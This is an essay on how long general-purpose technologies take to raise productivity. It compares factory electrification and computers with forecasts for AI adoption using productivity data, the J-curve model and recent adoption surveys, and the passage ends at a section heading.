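# Electricity, computers and the speed of AI's economic impact: using historical diffusion lags in forecasts

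## What happened with electricity and computers

Electricity and computers each took decades to measurably raise productivity in the United States. Many forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow a similar course, and they use the two cases to estimate how long AI that can do a large share of paid work will take to visibly affect the economy. Whether they are right to do so depends first on what happened in the two cases and why.

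Economists call a technology general-purpose when firms use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to start using a technology. Diffusion is the technology's spread through an economy, including the changes in organisation, skills and law needed to use it fully. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and having a large economic effect. To measure that effect, economists mostly look at growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in measured capital and labour does not explain. If output rises by 5% while capital and hours worked, weighted by their shares of income, together rise by 3%, TFP has grown by 2%.

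The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). He pointed out that the first practical light bulb (1879) and Edison's first power stations (1881) were about as old in 1900 as the memory chip (1969) and the microprocessor (1970) were in 1990 (passage reprinted in the newsletter essay *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*). In 1900 American factories still ran mostly on steam.

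### From shafts to wires

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that ran along the ceiling for the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the order of the work called for a different layout.

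Electric motors entered factories around 1883 but changed very little at first. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place; in textile mills, one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s, some manufacturers adopted what engineers called group drive, installing several motors that each turned a short shaft for its own cluster of machines. One department could then stop while another worked late. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a factory at the top of that range saved less than 1% of its total costs.

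The last step was unit drive, with a separate motor on every machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive and usually cost somewhat more to install. But without the shafts, a manufacturer could line machines up in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, carry portable tools to a heavy workpiece, and extend the building without rehanging anything. Walls and roofs no longer had to support tons of shafting, so new factories could be lighter, and often had a single storey. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University who collected manufacturers' experiences in 1901, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. That figure is probably generous, because it came from early enthusiasts describing their own plants, but it is still many times larger than anything an owner could save on coal.

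The large gain came from redesigning the factory, which was slow. Owners with a working steam plant saw no profit in scrapping it, and David gave this as the main reason for the delay. Toolmakers had to rebuild their products around the motor, and by 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their range. Cheap power from the grid came later still. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity on site, and utilities became the main supplier only in the following decade. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine used line shafts until 1962.

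### How much of the lag is arithmetic

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and passed 50% only in the 1920s. Devine's series puts the shift slightly earlier, with 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The difference matters little for motors as a whole, and David's date also covers the smaller motors that drove individual machines, which are the ones that matter for the argument.

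Manufacturing productivity growth picked up late, but sharply. TFP grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, according to figures that Crafts (2001) cites in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*. From 1919 to 1929, factory output rose by 64% while hours of work fell by 5%. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries.

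Some delay of this kind follows from simple algebra. Suppose a new method saves the same fraction of costs wherever firms use it, and let s be the share of production that uses it. The gain in any one year then depends on how much s rises in that year. Diffusion often follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which

yearly rise in s = k × s × (1 − s)

where k sets the speed. The rise is small at the start, when few firms have the technology, and small again at the end, when few are left to convert. At s = 0.05 the product s(1 − s) is 0.0475; at s = 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 0.25. At 5% diffusion, then, the yearly gain is only about a fifth of what it will be at the halfway point, and at 11% it is about two fifths.

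A logistic curve fits factory electrification fairly well. If it passes through 5% in 1899 and 53% in 1919, it gives 10% for 1904, 20% for 1909 and 84% for 1929. The recorded values are 11%, 25% and 78%.

The s(1 − s) rule is an approximation that holds when the saving is small. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, derives the exact version for labour productivity:

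productivity growth = β / (1 − βs) × yearly rise in s

Here β is the fraction of labour per unit of output that the new method saves. The term 1 − βs shrinks as the technology spreads, so growth peaks after 50% diffusion. The peak comes at 53% diffusion if the method saves a fifth of the labour, 59% if it saves half, and 76% if it saves nine tenths. In the last case, growth at 5% diffusion is only 9% of its peak. If the method also improves as more firms gain experience with it, the peak comes even later.

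This is not the whole explanation. By Devine's figures, the electric share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, and by 25 points between 1919 and 1929. If every motor had brought the same benefit, productivity should have grown about as fast in both decades, but it grew much more slowly in the first. The First World War may account for some of the shortfall. The better explanation is that the motors of the 1920s went into redesigned factories, while many of the earlier ones did not.

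David and Wright give changes in the labour market nearly as much weight as electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, kept workers longer and had a strong reason to use them better. The causes of this change were largely independent of electric power, and it happened to come at the same time.

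### The computer age and the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have called this the Solow paradox ever since. Growth in American output per hour of work slowed from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

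David answered that computers were not yet everywhere, as measured by their share of the services that businesses got from all their durable equipment. Using estimates by the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, he calculated that this share was 0.56% in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. By this measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had by the start of the century, so it was too early to be disappointed.

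However, the two percentages measure slightly different things. Motors eventually replaced nearly all steam drive, but computers will never supply all the services of business equipment, which includes trucks and lathes. We therefore don't know what percentage would mark the halfway point of a logistic curve for computers.

David's account of how offices used computers is better supported. Many companies set up their new personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframes, much as factories had once attached electric motors to their old drive shafts. Support, training and lost time could bring a business's total cost of owning a computer to ten times the purchase price. The national accounts did not record retraining and reorganisation as investment. Later economists incorporated this omission into the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity growth first understates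 and later overstates the true rate.

Productivity growth accelerated around 1995. Crafts, drawing on work by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, puts the contribution of information and communications technology (ICT) to American growth at 0.79 percentage points a year in 1991–95 and 1.86 points in 1996–2000. TFP growth outside the industries that make ICT also picked up, roughly doubling its contribution. This looked like the pattern David had described, but productivity growth fell back to roughly its earlier pace after about 2004.

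Fast productivity growth lasted much longer after factory electrification than after the spread of computers. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) estimates that TFP in the American private economy grew by 1.86% a year from 1929 to 1941 and was still growing by 2.21% a year between 1960 and 1973. Many other inventions contributed to this growth, so these figures don't measure the effect of electricity. A forecaster who relied on the computer case, the more recent of the two, would predict a boom of about ten years and no lasting change in the growth rate.

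### How well the comparison holds up

In 1998, the economist Jack Triplett argued that the timetable of factory electrification was no guide to computers, because the price of computing power had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity. Firms should adopt a technology earlier if its price falls faster.

David replied that the real price of computer services (hardware and software together) fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, according to Sichel's estimate, while the real price of electric power fell by 7.0% a year between 1899 and 1948. He conceded that comparing a six-year period with a fifty-year one was awkward, so he looked for a period at the same early stage of electrification. From 1892 to 1902, the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year. The decline then quickened to 6.8% a year over the next decade and to 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

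The growth rates match more closely. The smaller motors' share of factory power rose by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of equipment services rose by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997.

This reply is weaker than it looks. In the best-matched decade, the price comparison favours Triplett by a factor of six, and David reaches parity only by using later years. By David's own account, the price of new computer hardware for a given performance was falling by around 20% a year. His figure of 7.9% is lower because it includes software, which improved far more slowly. He defended including it on the ground that bloated software used up much of the extra speed, which is plausible. The computer growth rate also relies on an extrapolation from 1992 to 1997, and the comparison is between a quality-adjusted series and one that counts plain horsepower.

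David also had a better argument, that the speed of the change depended on how hard it was to alter everything around the motor, not on the price of the new input. With cheap electricity, factories still had to be rearranged, and a faster fall in prices does not by itself make that easier.

Crafts tests the comparison in another way, by asking how much each technology added to growth. The method, growth accounting, multiplies the growth of each new kind of capital by its share of national income, then adds the productivity gains in the industries that make the technology and any spillovers, meaning TFP gains among its users. Computer hardware, for example, grew by 28.8% a year from 1974 to 1990 but earned only 1% of national income, so it added about 0.29 percentage points a year. Adding the other components gives these totals:

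| Technology | Period | Added to yearly growth (percentage points) | Share of growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 3.8% |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2.4% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 23.6% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28.2% |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47.0% |
| ICT, US | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30.4% |
| ICT, US | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 54.6% |
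| ICT, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56.3% |

James Watt improved the steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British growth for the next sixty years. Computers contributed to growth quickly by comparison. Crafts concludes that the Solow paradox came largely from unrealistic expectations. A new kind of capital starts out as a tiny part of the economy, so even very fast growth in it adds little to overall growth.

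Two of the inputs are open to question. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that without the adjustment the ICT figures before 1995 would be a little under 0.2 points lower, close to electricity's 0.56. The electricity figure for the 1920s is less reliable. About 0.7 of its 0.98 points comes from spillovers, which are based on a single regression by David and Wright that attributes 2.4 points of yearly TFP growth in manufacturing to unit drive. Without the spillovers, electricity added about 0.3 points a year in its best decade.

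Sixteen years later Crafts returned to the question with Gerben Bakker and Pieter Woltjer, and they found a smaller role for electricity. They rebuilt the American productivity figures for 38 sectors and allowed for the rapid rise in schooling, which lowered estimated TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 from 1.7% a year to 1.3%. Four clusters of "great inventions" (electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications and entertainment) directly account for about 38% of that growth. This share includes all the gains in wholesale and retail trade, on the assumption that they came from the new technologies; without trade, it falls to 21%. Electricity's direct share must be smaller still, since it is only one of the four clusters.

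Bakker and colleagues also reject the claim that spillovers from electricity and the other great inventions drove the rest. But they confirm that manufacturing, with about a quarter of the economy's value added, produced around three quarters of TFP growth in the 1920s. The surge that David described was therefore real, but how much of it was due to the electric motor is still disputed. The forty years from Edison's power stations to the 1920s measure electricity's lag only to the extent that electricity caused the surge.

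David never offered the forty years as a forecast. His 2000 paper defending the analogy against Triplett also sets strict limits on it. David wrote that close numerical resemblances between the two cases are more likely than not to be coincidences. That must include the matching growth rates of 26%. In 1990, the history of the dynamo could support one modest claim, that it was perhaps too early to give up on computers. It could not establish that a surge would come, or when, or that computers would follow the curve of the electric motor. David saw "nothing foreordained" in how a general-purpose technology spreads, because that depends on what firms and governments decide and expect.

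## Why some expect AI to take decades

The case for a long lag rests on the slow pace of complementary investment, the spending on new processes, training, layouts and software that a technology needs before it pays off. This also explains the dynamo's long lag, but the argument doesn't require AI to follow the same timetable. Economists have built a formal model of how such spending affects productivity figures, and two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have traced the steps between a laboratory result and everyday use.

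### The productivity J-curve

Retrained staff and redesigned processes are intangible capital: valuable assets without physical form. National accounts mostly leave it out. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this omission distorts measured TFP. Their model starts from an identity:

true output = measured output + unmeasured intangible investment

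Two opposite errors follow. While firms are building up intangible capital, statisticians count the labour and machinery that go into the work but not the result, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later the intangible capital helps to produce ordinary goods and services. Statisticians count these goods but not the capital behind them, and they attribute the extra output to productivity, so measured growth is too high. In symbols,

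error in measured productivity growth = h × (m − i) + (1 − h) × c × u

Here h is the share of true output that goes into unmeasured intangible investment, m is measured productivity growth and i is the growth of that investment. In the second term, c is the income that intangible capital earns as a share of measured output, and u is the growth of the intangible capital stock. Early on, unmeasured investment grows fast and the stock is tiny, so the first term is larger and the error is negative. The second term becomes larger once the stock is large.

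Suppose an economy produces 100 in year 0, all of it measured, and uses the same labour and physical capital every year. In year 1 true output rises to 102, but 5 of that goes into unmeasured retraining and redesign. Measured output is 97, so measured productivity falls by 3% while true productivity rises by 2%. In year 2 firms spend another 5, and the first year's redesign adds 1 to output. In year 3 the spending stops, and the two years of redesign together add 2.

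| Year | True output | Retraining and redesign | Measured output | Measured productivity growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 102 | 5 | 97 | −3.0% | +2.0% |
| 2 | 103 | 5 | 98 | +1.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | +6.1% | 0 |

True productivity does not grow in years 2 and 3, because the extra output comes from extra, unmeasured capital. The error in measured productivity growth goes from −5 percentage points to +1 and then +6.1, and this dip and rise gives the J-curve its name. By year 3, measured productivity is 4% above its starting level, twice the true gain. The difference is the return on the 10 units of uncounted investment.

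### Estimating the hidden capital

Since intangible capital is missing from the accounts, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for it in share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, the difference may be the value of unrecorded assets. The researchers compared the market values of American listed companies from 1962 to 2017 with what the companies owned. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, while a dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) was associated with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on what else the researchers controlled for.

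They had no such company data for computer hardware and software, so they assumed that each dollar of computer capital goes with $10 of market value, which implies about $9 of hidden capital for every dollar of recorded capital. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson and others had put the market value at about $12, give or take $4.

With these figures, true TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the whole gap to hardware and software, mostly software. R&D made almost no difference, although companies spend heavily on it. Hidden investment distorts measured productivity growth only when it grows at a different pace from the rest of the capital stock, and R&D spending had been steady for decades. Software spending was still growing quickly in 2017, more than twenty years after its J-curve began.

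The 15.9% depends heavily on the assumed $10, and lower values give a smaller gap. The method also requires investors to price companies correctly and markets to be competitive. Monopoly profits would also raise a company's market value, and the method would count that increase as hidden capital.

Adjusting for hidden investment also does not explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, while adjusted growth fell by more, from 2.20% to 0.71%. Hidden investment was substantial in both periods, so including it raised both figures.

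Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI-related hidden investment would have had to reach $107 billion in 2017 to account for American output growing 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. Companies were investing an estimated $26 to $39 billion a year in AI, so each dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment alongside it. The researchers found that ratio plausible for 2017. But AI spending had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so it could explain little of the slowdown up to then, and they describe the overall effect as small but growing.

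Even for 2017, this calculation gives a high estimate of how much AI investment lowered measured growth. In the worked example, firms spend 5 on redesign in both year 1 and year 2, but only the first round lowers measured growth, because growth depends on the change in hidden investment, not its level. To lower 2017 growth by 0.55 percentage points, nearly all of the $107 billion would have had to be an increase over 2016.

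### Delayed figures and delayed benefits

The J-curve model describes errors in measured productivity, and in the example true productivity rises in the first year. People often cite the model as the reason AI's benefits will take a long time to arrive, but it does not show that. The same three economists had earlier made a separate claim, under the name "implementation lag", that reorganisation delays the real benefits.

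The implementation lag and the J-curve can each occur without the other. A factory owner of 1900 who kept a working steam plant and waited was not building hidden capital. Productivity at that factory was flat, and the statistics were accurate. Both effects stem from the need for complementary investment, and they will often occur together. Even a pure J-curve involves some waiting, since nobody can consume the 5 units that go into redesign. But a forecast that AI will take decades depends on the implementation lag. The J-curve implies only that official figures will be a poor guide in the meantime.

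This makes the theory hard to test. Weak productivity figures are consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and a technology that does very little, so proponents can interpret every disappointing year as the bottom of the curve.

A J-curve can hide a good deal of growth for a few years, but it can't hide a large effect indefinitely. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing, so hiding one percentage point of growth every year for ten years would require hidden investment to rise by roughly 10% of output. Meanwhile, the returns on earlier investment would be raising measured growth.

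Finding the hidden investment itself would also help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that if spending on a new technology brings no significant intangible capital with it, the technology does not qualify as general-purpose at that point. They detect such capital through share prices, which is a weak test during an investment boom, when prices may reflect hopes about AI more than anything companies have built. Following individual firms for several years would give better evidence, by showing whether those that adopt AI reorganise, whether they lose output while doing so, and whether they later overtake similar firms that did not adopt it.

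### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a study. Brynjolfsson is a co-author, so it is not an independent check on the theory, but the data are unusually good. The US Census Bureau asked some 28,500 manufacturing plants about AI in a compulsory survey for 2021. A second data set covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and the paper follows the surviving firms to 2021. Both data sets predate ChatGPT. "AI" here means systems such as machine vision for quality control, or software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance.

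In a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. When asked what had prevented or delayed adoption, 43% of plant managers named cost and 28% said they had no use for AI. Low adoption does not always mean a lag, as the second answer shows.

The authors scored each plant on how widely it used AI. Among otherwise similar plants, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33% lower TFP. Better-run plants are probably more likely to adopt AI, so this comparison may understate the loss. To better estimate the causal effect, the authors used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise had held them back, which should affect a plant's productivity only through its use of AI. They estimated that the same increase in AI use cut TFP by about 44%.

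That figure applies only to the roughly 3% of plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the skills. These plants were also less digitised than average, so the figure does not show how AI affects a typical factory. It also depends on an assumption that nobody can test directly, although there is an indirect check. In workshops that make small custom orders, and in firms with a single plant, expertise made no difference to adoption and no clear difference to productivity.

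The losses came from older plants, where TFP fell sharply. The authors found no clear effect among plants less than 25 years old. They estimate that about half of the older plants' loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked. For example, shop-floor workers stopped taking part in reviews of performance figures, and fewer employees knew the production targets. Plants that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Firms whose strategy was to expand into new markets lost less than others.

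McElheran and colleagues describe these losses as costly adjustment, not just mismeasurement, meaning that the plants did produce less with the inputs they had. Their study therefore supports the implementation lag more than it supports the formal J-curve model.

The later gains were small. Between 2017 and 2021, employment grew by 0.8% more, revenue by 0.5% more and labour productivity by 0.3% more at firms with an AI score one standard deviation higher. In the same data, the same difference in AI use was associated with a loss of about 2% in value added between 2012 and 2017, after allowing for inputs. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that four years of gains made up only a fraction of the loss. The estimates of the gains also exclude firms that closed, and the paper acknowledges that they are less secure than the estimates of the losses. There is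 therefore good evidence for the initial fall in a J-curve, but much weaker evidence for the later rise. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a chatbot that an office worker can start using in an afternoon.

### Speed limits from the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar forecast with a different argument. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread the way electricity and the internet did. Narayanan's slides on their joint work, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages, each with its own measure of progress and speed limit. "Uplift studies" are experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

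| Stage | Example | How researchers measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Product development | AI code editor | Uplift studies | Capable models are often unreliable; the last details are hard |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools; safety |
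| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research. Building the next language model is invention, and turning it into a better research tool for lawyers is product development. The last stage is persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work. Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. For example, a model may pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that answering such questions is not what lawyers do at work.

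The number of people using AI can also overstate how much they use it. Narayanan cites early estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of those hours, labour productivity would rise by about 0.1 to 0.9%.

Slow adoption then holds back invention. Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet, and Narayanan argues that this source has run out and that AI must now learn by doing. It can do so only where people already use it. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. Developers of a safety-critical system have to start in a small area, find the failures, fix them and expand. More computing power doesn't remove the need for test driving, and nobody can responsibly skip these steps because failures kill people. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) point out in *AGI is not a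 milestone* that AI cannot fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think it should not.

Radiology is their best-known case, though it supports a slightly different point, because AI was adopted quickly there but did not replace the staff. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, has since put more than 250 AI models to use, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. Narayanan notes that nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI that would explain why they have not been replaced. One possibility he raises is that a job is more than a bundle of separate tasks.

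The argument has force because most of the limits on AI's diffusion lie outside the AI itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply it even to systems that can improve themselves. If a perfect model appeared tomorrow, companies would still need products built on it, trained staff, new procedures and legal permission. For the same reason, they deny that artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would be a sudden shock to the economy. They accept that self-improving AI might have some abrupt effects, even if wide diffusion stayed slow.

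The argument's weak point is its estimate of decades, because a list of obstacles explains why there should be a lag but not how long it should last. Kapoor and Narayanan base that estimate on electricity, computing and the internet, so their forecast is open to the same doubts about whether those timetables apply to AI. Safety also limits some uses far more than others. A hospital has to proceed carefully with a system that recommends treatment, but an error in a draft advertisement does little harm. Kapoor and Narayanan want society to keep some of the limits, and a country or company that disagreed could move faster. Critics add that uptake may be slow simply because today's AI still lacks abilities that the work requires.

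### The light bulb and the dynamo

Both arguments for a long lag assume that AI is a general-purpose technology. Syverson (2026) considers this plausible but leaves open whether AI will speed up productivity growth, by how much and for how long. In *Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Byrne, Kane and Soto (2026) illustrate the possibilities with two electrical inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but the effect faded once everyone had one. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, so growth stayed higher for much longer.

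If AI makes the economy 10% more productive once everyone uses it, and adoption takes twenty years, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher during those years. If AI is like the light bulb, growth then returns to its old rate, and output stays 10% higher than it would have been without AI. If it is like the dynamo, new products and methods keep adding to growth after everyone has adopted the original technology.

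The distinction affects the length of the lag as well as the size of the gain. A light bulb works the same evening in an existing room, whereas the dynamo needed new factories. Someone who thinks of AI as a better light bulb should therefore expect a fairly quick and limited gain, while someone who thinks of it as a dynamo should expect a large gain after a wait of decades. However, a general-purpose technology does not guarantee a long boom. Krugman argues that commentators who cite electrification should give equal weight to the computer boom, which faded early.

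Spending on complementary investments can distinguish a technology whose gains depend on them from one like the light bulb, which needs hardly any, before the gains arrive. By 2017, the last year Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined, AI spending was still too small for their method to show which kind of technology AI is.

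## Why others expect AI to spread much faster

People who expect AI to spread faster accept most of this history but argue that AI either skips the slow steps or can carry them out itself.

### Equipment already in place

Before a factory could use electricity, somebody had to build a power station and run wires, and the large gains came only after the plant was redesigned. People can use a chatbot on a phone or laptop they already own. Many firms already rent computing from cloud providers, and when a developer improves a model, customers everywhere can use the new version the same day.

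Surveys indicate that people began using generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, faster than they began using personal computers (PCs) or the internet. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) draws on a regular survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. It reports that 54.6% of them used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. PCs took three years to reach 20%, according to VentureBeat, and the internet took two years, according to Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024).

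These comparisons depend on the starting date chosen for each technology. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* counts from the first mass-market version, which for PCs was the IBM PC of 1981. An IBM PC also cost well over a thousand dollars, while ChatGPT has always had a free version.

At work, however, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in a working paper with the same title that generative AI was spreading only about as fast as the PC had. Between August 2024 and August 2025, use outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7%, but use at work rose only from 33.3% to 37.4%, Quality Digest reports. By 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed.

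This is a problem for the argument. Workplaces adopted AI no faster than they had adopted computers, even though an office in the 1980s had to buy every computer and an office in 2023 only had to open a website. So equipment was probably not the main obstacle, which fits David's reply to Triplett that cheap power did not make factories any easier to rearrange.

Longer-run evidence has the same limitation. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones, which supports the view that lags have been getting shorter. However, the lag Comin and Hobijn measured ends when a technology arrives in a country, and AI has already arrived almost everywhere. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that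 poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

Most people's use of AI at work is still light. In late 2024, 27% of American workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, but only 10% used it every workday. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which of those AI helped with. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six exceeded 70%. Among individual tasks, two in five exceeded 20% and none exceeded 70%.

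They also found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen as people learn, though it is unclear how quickly. Surveys of firms are little help, because a company with one enthusiastic department may count as an adopter. In one survey, about 30% of American businesses with more than 250 employees report using AI, while 88% of the mostly large firms in a McKinsey survey report using it in at least one part of the business, according to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*.

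Heavier use also requires new equipment after all, namely data centres and power. In his introduction to *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects total investment in AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. Builders are scarce, and International Business Times' *Construction Needs 349,000 New Workers in 2026* (2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that the industry will lack more than two million skilled tradespeople by 2028. There is also public opposition. Erlich's *Construction's Data Center Gamble* (2026) cites an August 2026 poll in which 75% of Americans opposed building data centres.

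These limits matter little for a worker who asks a chatbot a few questions a day, but much more for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. By the end of August 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most were each running more than $7,000 worth a day. A million people using agents at that rate for 250 days a year would need $1.75 trillion of computing, although prices will probably fall. Still, one new data centre can serve thousands of firms, whereas each factory owner had to rebuild their own factory.

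### Hiring instead of installing

An AI that could do a whole job might spread differently from a tool. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do to fit in. Patel (2025) quotes this comparison in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and argues that such an AI would be even easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned. Hiring a person is risky, but an employer that had vetted one copy of the AI could start as many more as it needed.

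Patel used this to explain why AI was not yet doing more. Companies hire people all the time, and knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI could do their work, companies would already be spending trillions on it. Patel dismissed slow diffusion as "cope", an excuse that hides what the models can't do. Revenue is an imperfect test, since competition can push the price of AI far below the value of its work. But low prices are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, which Patel put at four orders of magnitude.

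The comparison with immigrants shows why redesign might matter less this time. The first factory motors also replaced the steam engine without any redesign, but they saved only fuel, a tiny part of a factory's costs. Labour is the largest cost of many businesses, so an AI that took over existing jobs could save a great deal before anyone changed the organisation around it.

However, immigrants, unlike AI, can sign a contract, hold a professional licence and answer in court for their mistakes. A company that gives a job to an AI must decide which accounts and payments the AI can access, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Bick and colleagues suggest that such concerns may already be limiting AI use. Adoption is low in some work that involves care or safety, and clerical workers use AI less than predictions of its usefulness would imply, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules.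 Vetting one copy also has a drawback, because any flaw the employer misses will be in every copy.

Immigrants don't always fit in immediately either. Foreign-trained doctors, for example, often spend years requalifying. Their experience seems a fair guide to how AI will enter medicine, but a poor guide to the many jobs that require no licence. Companies already rely on contracts and insurance when they hire contractors they barely know, and AI suppliers could offer similar terms. The need to hold someone accountable could therefore delay AI by many years in some professions without delaying it by decades everywhere.

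For now, employers mostly treat AI as a tool. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that most firms surveyed in the bank's district, which covers part of the Midwest and South, expected AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the next year.

### AI that does the integration work

Much of the cost of computers came after the purchase, from connecting old systems, converting records and training staff. AI can write the connecting code, convert the records and answer new users' questions, so part of the complementary investment it needs becomes cheaper as models improve. That could not happen with electricity, because a better motor did not help anyone plan a factory.

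How much time AI can save depends on how much of the delay is technical. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to put AI to full use. It spends 12 months connecting systems and training staff, then 12 months getting approvals, negotiating with employees and reorganising departments. If AI makes the technical half ten times faster, the project takes 13.2 months. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project still takes 12.1 months. Beyond a certain point, better AI barely shortens the project, because the other steps still take 12 months.

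Some of those steps are hard for AI to speed up. A regulator may insist on months of trials, or the law may require a human signature. A manager who stands to lose staff has reason to resist even a well-planned reorganisation. These are among the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

A comparison between countries supports this reply. In 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the European countries surveyed, although much the same models were available. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute an important share of the difference to the kinds of workers and firms in each country. They also find that use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI. The link may run partly in the other direction, since firms that expect to gain more from AI have more reason to encourage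 it. Even so, gaps like these are hard to explain by what the models can do.

### New firms instead of rebuilt ones

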